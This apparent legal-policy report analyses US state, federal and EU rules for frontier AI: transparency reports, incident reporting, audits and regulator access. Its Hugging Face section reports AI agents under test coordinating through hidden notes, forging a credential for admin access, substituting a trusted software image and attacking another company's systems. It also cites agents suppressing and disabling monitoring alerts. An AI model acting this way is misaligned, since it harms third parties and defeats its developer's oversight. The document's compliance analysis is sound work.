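The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which made it due on 1 August. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was finished on time. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans as saying that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August.

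On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know. Neither the government nor a company has to reveal the result of a review, or even that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra went through the process because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to say that the company had submitted it.

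The available accounts of what the framework covers come from unnamed sources and from Sacks, and they are not fully consistent. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people who spoke to Politico said that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. Sacks said the framework was for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would leave out routine new versions.

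The order itself mentions none of these limits. It refers to a threshold of cyber capability, whatever the price of the model, the country it comes from or whether anyone can download it. Suppose three models all score above the NSA's threshold:

| Model | Under the order's text | Under the reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, far better at hacking than any before it | Covered | Covered |
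| Open-weight model with the same score | Covered | Apparently left out |
| Small update that makes the closed model slightly better | Covered | Left out on Sacks's account, perhaps covered as "state-of-the-art" |

Open-weight models are the most troubling of these because nobody can recall them after release. Nolan notes that leaving them out would also exclude the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. Developers of open models might welcome lighter treatment, but some fear that customers will prefer closed products that appear to have government approval. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit an open-weight model.

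In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. The groups accept that the government may have to withhold some parts for national security, but argue that showing the rules only to the largest companies disadvantages everyone else.

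The government could publish the category of models it wants to see while keeping the tests secret. Secrecy for the tests is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the results could help foreign hackers. De Mooy points to export controls, where officials have long published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. A similar public limit for AI models would let a small developer find out whether it should be talking to the NSA.

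Other voluntary federal guidance is much clearer about unreleased systems. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the practices are mainly for organisations training or evaluating agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, singled out agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". The scope depends on what an organisation is doing with an agent, so the practices apply months before anyone plans a release, even if the company calls the model experimental.

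The instruments compare as follows:

| Commitment | Models covered | Trigger | Internal-only models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Generative models above the "current industry frontier" | Mostly a major public release | Security of weights | The company |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced | Deployment, and training "as appropriate" | Partly | The company |
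| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Deployments that might reach a capability threshold | New or updated deployment | Significant agents that advance the frontier | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic policy, before February 2026 | Models notably more capable than the last one assessed | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Yes | Anthropic's leadership |
| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | Models at a Critical Capability Level | External launch | Large-scale use, for AI research levels | Google DeepMind |
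| White House Accord, 2026 | "Frontier models", apparently undefined | Training and deployment | Probably | The company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Planned release to trusted partners | No review period | NSA Director sets the threshold |

### Disputes over coverage

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanied its major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a separate card. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, the company's head of safety systems said GPT-4.1 didn't surpass the company's o3 in intelligence and raised different safety considerations from a frontier model. OpenAI also published some safety test results for GPT-4.1.

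The strength of that answer depends on the pledge. OpenAI had a fair argument under the Seoul definition, because GPT-4.1 didn't match the strongest existing models overall. Its argument was poor under the fixed reading of the 2023 commitments, because GPT-4.1 was a major public release and plainly more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI should have published a report. OpenAI could answer that "current" meant April 2025, an argument the drafters could have prevented by adding a date.

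Google's dispute was about when a release triggers the commitment to publish safety information. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, its usual safety summary, until 16 April. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. Critics then complained that the card left out important safety information. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

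Nobody disputed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model. The critics' best point was that the public was already using it, so calling the release "experimental" didn't reduce people's exposure to any danger. Google's explanation would be harder to use today under California's law, which exempts outside access from the deployment duties only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. People who used the model for their own work were hardly using it mainly to evaluate it, even if Google could say it wanted their feedback.

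Everyone agreed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, but there was a dispute over a duty within the framework. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group argued that this also broke SB 53.

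OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Using indirect tests and internal experts, it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Critics said the published text was not ambiguous.

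OpenAI's interpretation is a sensible safety policy, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out an attack unprompted. But outsiders can only hold a company to the words it published, and OpenAI explained what it had meant while releasing the model that those words seemed to cover. Its position would have been stronger if it had corrected the framework before the release.

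### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

Before 2026, losing such an argument damaged a company's reputation somewhat. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, and a breach can lead to civil penalties. The Midas Project can complain to the Attorney General, but it can't sue for the penalties itself.

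The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models as the statute defines them, so a company can't use its own scope clause to exclude one. If GPT-4.1 had been released in 2026 and had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI couldn't have excluded it from the required framework on the grounds that a better model existed. OpenAI could still have set lighter testing for a model unlikely to be dangerous, because each company chooses its own thresholds and methods.

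The Attorney General would also have to sue over the document written to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy wouldn't by itself violate the statutory framework. If a company uses one document for both purposes, the state can enforce more of its promises, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep two documents.

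SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a large frontier developer is following its framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, this exception could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied if the claim relied on a reasonable but mistaken reading of the framework. The exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply.

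Companies can still change their frameworks. After a material change, a large frontier developer has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change, so for up to a month outsiders may be checking a release against a text that no longer applies. A company can also weaken a promise before releasing a model that would have broken it. The Act requires the company to disclose the change, but if the revised framework still meets the statutory requirements, the Attorney General can enforce only the revised version.

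## Working out what must be published or reported

A company with a covered model can work out what it must disclose by listing the events that trigger a duty. Under the three state laws, a company triggers a duty when it becomes a large frontier developer, deploys a model, learns of a critical safety incident or uses a model internally.

| Trigger | Who owes the duty | California | New York | Illinois |
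|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a large frontier developer | Large developers | Publish a framework and review it yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same, plus a yearly independent audit, both from 2028 |
| Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Transparency report on the company's website, by the time of deployment | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
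| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | DIGIT, within 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Summary to the Office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Summary to DIGIT every quarter, or on a schedule it agrees to | Summary to the agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

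The wording comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act, and the final bill the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor.

### The framework

A developer's frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it thinks a model could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally evades the developer's oversight.

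California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, so a general paragraph on incident response might satisfy California but not New York. A company that wants one framework for all three states should write it to New York's standard.

A large developer's framework also partly determines when the developer must publish a new transparency report, because one of the framework's ten subjects is how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to need one. If the framework counted a modification as substantial only when the model scored higher on a test of biological knowledge, an update that let the model work unsupervised for twice as long would need no new report. A definition this narrow would give the Attorney General a reason to argue that the framework doesn't comply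 with the law. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so for them "substantially modified" has its ordinary meaning.

During 2027 a large developer in Illinois must summarise assessments made under its framework, although the state doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice it can use the one it already publishes for California.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer's transparency report must contain seven things:

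- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A small developer could fit all this on half a page without mentioning any dangers. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its framework. A system card or model card that contains this information is enough.

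When the report is due depends on the definition of "deploy", which requires a third party to receive the model, but none of the laws defines "third party". A sister company that uses the developer's model might be one, because it is a separate legal person. The law treats affiliates as one group only when adding up their revenue, so publishing the report is safer than relying on that rule to argue that a sister company is not a third party.

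### When an incident counts

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

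Deception of the developer is the only event that counts as a critical safety incident before anyone has been harmed. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it as one until somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty again. The deaths, injuries or damage must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. If an AI agent carried out 30 unrelated thefts of $40 million each, they would not qualify, because the threshold of more than $1 billion applies to each incident and not to the $1.2 billion total. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage either. The laws also exclude risks from information already public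 in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Besides incident reports, these limits affect the framework, the transparency report's risk summaries and the internal-use summaries. All three concern catastrophic risk, so a developer can leave out smaller dangers, however likely they are.

### When the deadline starts

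California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". If a company learns the facts on Monday and then spends two weeks deciding whether they meet the definition, the better reading is that the 15 days start on Monday, since otherwise a slow legal review would postpone the deadline.

In New York and Illinois, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In New York, the period can also start with a formal determination, but a company can't safely wait for one because it will usually form a reasonable belief earlier. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the 72-hour deadline among New York's marked departures from California's law.

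None of the laws specifies whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see an agent break out of a test weeks before any manager hears about it. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, so a developer needs a rule for quickly passing such observations to someone who knows the legal definition.

The 24-hour notice can go to the police or another public safety agency, but it might not replace the ordinary report. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a company could read as an exemption from the ordinary report. Illinois doesn't use those words. Filing both takes little extra work, and otherwise the agency that runs the incident system may never learn of the case.

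### Summaries of internal-use risk

A large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it makes no assessment, it may have nothing to send. But it must also describe in its framework how it assesses that risk, and it must comply with the framework. If it never assesses the risk, it will probably violate the framework requirements.

"Internal use" probably includes testing. The states' incident forms include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use, and an evaluation inside the company fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase. A developer that summarises only the risks from its engineers' coding assistants could therefore leave out testing, which may be its most dangerous internal activity.

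### Redactions, confidentiality and penalties

A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

This permission covers published documents but not incident reports or internal-use summaries, which go to the state in confidence and are exempt from public records laws. The public will see only anonymised totals of the incidents that officials have reviewed, in annual reports starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

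Each state's Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or fails to follow its own framework. California allows up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that failed to file three required summaries could face up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, if each failure counted as a separate violation.

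### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act relies more on documents that go to regulators. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the model's training compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are partly exempt, as described earlier.

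Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against attack and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply, adds detail:

| Document | Recipient | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | AI Office | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model; access within five business days after that |
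| Model report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market |
| First report of a serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Updates on an unresolved incident | Same | At least every four weeks |
| Final incident report | Same | Within 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The model report describes the model, explains why the provider considers its risks acceptable, and documents the evaluations and safeguards behind that judgment. The public may get only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, requires a public report at release but doesn't require the company to send the state the full assessment behind it.

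The first incident report is due within two days if the model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, far more than the state penalties.

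### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on Artifactory, a server meant to supply software packages, and some reach the internet. Around 26 May an internal team notices some of this. |
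| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gain administrator access to the server. An alert goes off, but the on-call staff advise that the evaluation needn't stop. |
| 5–7 July | After the server fails, responders find the compromise and take the server offline. OpenAI adds protections and restarts its cyber evaluations. |
| 8–9 July | Agents exploit new flaws in the server and reach the internet. |
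| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack, and it tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of this activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers commercially, also took part. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production machine, and another read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

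The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis. According to METR's August 2026 report, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The report concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their assignment left out the decision of 27 June and the discovery of 5 July, which matter most for deciding when OpenAI knew enough to report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded more quickly to some early signals.

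### Testing the incident against California's definition

This is an interpretation of SB 53's incident definition, which no court or agency is publicly known to have applied to these facts. It assumes that at least one of the two models took more than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model only as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol.

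The weights provision doesn't apply. OpenAI's account describes the agents taking credentials, code and data, but not anyone taking a model's weights or being injured.

It is harder to say whether a catastrophic risk materialised. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the kinds of conduct in the definition. But nobody has reported damage near $1 billion. The risk in question is one of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and it materialises only when one of those happens. A state lawyer could argue that the provision requires only "harm" and sets no minimum amount, but that reading is weak.

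OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, not if it only damages another company's computers.

The remaining criterion is deception, which requires that the model deceive its own developer. Fooling Hugging Face's systems, the best-known part of the incident, therefore doesn't count. The agents' actions against OpenAI are better evidence. In June they used a forged access token to get administrator rights from the package server. In July they stored their own software image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute.

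Forging a credential is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense. The definition doesn't require malice, so the forgery can count even if, as a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026), the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could argue that its agents tricked a server, which isn't the same as deceiving a company. But a developer controls its agents largely through software, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes.

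The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI. ExploitGym measures whether a model can develop working exploits for the weaknesses it is assigned. It wasn't designed to make models deceive OpenAI, which wanted them to solve the tasks rather than get the answers some other way. The events of May happened in training runs, so the exception wouldn't cover them.

The hardest element to prove is a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI described the incident as a "critical shift in the security landscape" and wrote that agents had successfully attacked hardened production systems. Those statements support the state's case, but breaking into one AI company is far from endangering more than 50 lives or a billion dollars of property. A court could decide either way. A cautious developer would have filed a report, because filings are confidential and wrongly deciding not to file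 could cost up to $1 million.

A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is subversion of monitoring, and it apparently happened outside any evaluation. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk had increased.

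### The same incident under the other rules

New York and Illinois would reach the same answer on whether the incident counts, because their definitions match California's. Neither law was in force in July 2026, but their deadlines would have been very different:

| If OpenAI knew enough on | California, 15 days | New York and Illinois, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June (first alert) | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
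| 5 July (server compromise) | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July (link to Hugging Face) | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

If the server compromise had been reportable, a 72-hour rule would have required a report to officials three days before agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems. California's deadline would have fallen a week after the attack ended. But a shorter deadline helps only if the definition of a reportable incident covers the server compromise, and on 5 July OpenAI knew of no outside victim.

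The EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, is the clearest fit. It lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a company must report, even if they involve no death, injury or deception. The main doubt is whether the EU rules apply to the internal model, since OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is therefore a firmer basis for a duty to report, if that model was on the EU market by then.

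No transparency report was due for the internal model, since OpenAI hadn't deployed it. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced a coalition of 15 states in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* and wrote that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. That conflicts with OpenAI's account, and a release would change the company's duties under SB 53.

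### What OpenAI reported, and what regulators have done

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later, sooner than any of the deadlines would have required if they ran from 20 July. It also told the package server's developer about the flaws OpenAI's agents had exploited. Public accounts don't make clear whether it filed a critical safety incident report with California's Office of Emergency Services or reported to the EU's AI Office. A California filing would be confidential. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, quotes Attorney General Bonta as saying in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", but that doesn't show that anyone filed the statutory report.

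Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. News accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53. Bonta has therefore publicly claimed that OpenAI acted unlawfully, but apparently hasn't said whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident. OpenAI says that it has been open about the incident and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

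California's choice of the Unfair Competition Law makes sense given how narrow the incident definition is. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, describes the law as covering unfair, unlawful or fraudulent practices. None of these requires an injury or a billion-dollar loss. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but a court might count many more if it treated each misleading statement to a consumer separately. Because the law covers unlawful practices, the state might also be able to use it, though this is untested, against a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident and is exempt from SB 53's own penalties.

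SB 53 could still matter to the dispute even if its definition of an incident doesn't apply. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If those assurances concerned catastrophic risk and were materially misleading, they could violate the Act's rule on false statements, unless its good-faith exception applies. The decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June could also have violated OpenAI's framework, depending on what OpenAI promised in it about responding to incidents. Both claims look easier to prove than a failure to report.

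The same suit cites 80 or more known incidents. Most may not have been reportable under SB 53, which covers a breakout that injures nobody only if it involved deception and showed increased catastrophic risk. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing such events, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which is a lower threshold for disclosure than the law sets. California's Legislature could similarly require a confidential report whenever a frontier model gets out of its test environment, whether or not anyone is hurt.

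### Errors a compliance check should catch

- **Treating a blog post as the report.** A public announcement doesn't meet the duty to report to the state, which also wants the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.
- **Waiting to identify the victim.** The deadline can start when staff learn that a model has deceived the company's controls, even if nobody yet knows what it did outside.
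- **Assuming that tests are exempt.** The exception covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. If a model injures someone during a test, the exception doesn't apply.
- **Copying the wrong definition.** SB 53's whistleblower chapter has its own, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes weight theft that damages only property. It helps determine which employees the law protects, and doesn't determine what the company must report.
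- **Redacting a confidential filing.** The permission to redact applies to published documents, so a company that blacks out parts of an internal-use summary needs some other legal basis.
- **Letting documents drift apart.** If a system card describes safeguards that the company has since dropped from its framework or its testing, the company may be making a false statement about its own compliance.

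## What regulators, auditors and outside evaluators may see

Developers write all the reports and notices that the state laws require, and they decide whether an event must be reported. An official who doubts a developer's account needs a right to demand more, such as the test results behind a risk summary or the logs behind a compute estimate.

California's SB 53 gives officials no routine right to inspect a developer's records or test its models. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under general state law, but needs a reason to investigate first. The EU's regulator has standing powers to question developers and examine their models. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor from 2028. Most other outsiders can examine an AI company's internal records or systems only if the company invites them.

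### Written questions from Brussels

*Article 91* of the consolidated EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer can reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for the reply.

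This power covers every general-purpose model, including those below the upper tier at 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a provider says that training its model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its technical documentation normally has to include the training compute, so the Commission can ask for that figure and then for the logs that support it. The EU can therefore check whether a model that its provider places in the lower tier belongs in the upper one. The state laws have no lower tier, so a company that says its model took just under 10^26 FLOP to train doesn't have to send the state any compute records.

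The Commission first used the power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

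In one set of requests, on security, the Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In another set, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the recipients at first. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she had named OpenAI and Anthropic and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests.

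Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to answer the letters, although their heading, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. By contrast, companies can ignore simple requests about AI systems, according to Mondaq. A model provider that ignores a first request still seems to risk little, since Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second before fining a company for not replying. A misleading answer is riskier, because the first letter already has to warn of fines for it.

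### Testing the model itself

If a provider's written answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate any of its general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but only for upper-tier models. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists several kinds of access that the Commission can demand:

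| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API (a connection for software) | Send the model questions and read its answers |
| Internal access, up to the level that employees have | Try unreleased versions, or versions without the usual filters |
| Model weights | Run the model independently, or fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities |
| System state | Inspect and change what is happening inside the system while it answers |
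| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Examine the software and computers that run the model |

Evaluators who have only API access can't be sure that the company has connected them to the model it sells. Deeper kinds of access help them check, but the Commission can't always demand every kind, because the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train its next version to pass. But providers also use logs to detect a thief using an evaluator's account. An independent body could hold the logs instead, though the Regulation doesn't mention this.

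The Commission chooses the outside experts. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, which could complicate the choice in a small field where many evaluators work for AI companies. The provider can object to an expert's independence or qualifications but has no veto. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and follow security procedures.

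Before August, the EU relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The EU's new powers may not always secure access, because a company can't safely comply with an EU request if the US forbids it to share the model. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur.

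The AI Office also has only about 125 staff. It prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice".

### Models that escape during testing

It is uncertain whether these powers cover a model that escapes before release, as OpenAI's internal research model did in July. Article 2(8) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four EU lawmakers, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected, but a Commission spokesman told AFP that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation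 of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same question.

The Commission has a good case when the company later sells the model, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything after the start of pre-training as part of one lifecycle. The case is much weaker for a model the company never intends to sell. With the Hugging Face attack, the Commission could avoid this problem by asking about GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved. Records of the whole attack would help show whether OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol were adequate, even if many of them concern the internal model. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, but OpenAI may have done this only as a precaution, so the notification doesn't settle the legal question.

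### The Illinois audit

The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor, so one that first qualifies on 1 January 2029 must do so by 1 April.

According to Cooley (2026), the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assesses its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate. These tasks don't necessarily involve testing a model, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework without finding out whether the framework's tests were any good.

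The developer chooses the auditor, but the two can't share a financial interest. The auditor must have relevant expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that these are the only qualifications, with no licence, registry or board to discipline a bad auditor. A developer could therefore look for a lenient auditor. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would address this by having the government license and oversee auditing organisations.

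Auditors get access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version. The law firm Cooley writes that the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive "the audit report", while another firm, Greenberg Traurig, writes that they receive the summary and the redacted version. If officials get only the redacted version, they may have to ask for the passages that matter most. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

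Whether an auditor can examine records about models below 10^26 depends on what counts as "necessary". A developer could argue that these records are irrelevant because the Act gives it no duties for those models. But an auditor can't confirm that the company published a transparency report for every frontier model it deployed without knowing which of its models are frontier models. The auditor has the better argument, at least for compute records. A demand for the smaller models' safety tests would be harder to justify.

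### Access by invitation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These allowed the institute to access major new models before and after release. The parties renegotiated the agreements in 2026. The agreements are separate from the classified cyber reviews under Executive Order 14409.

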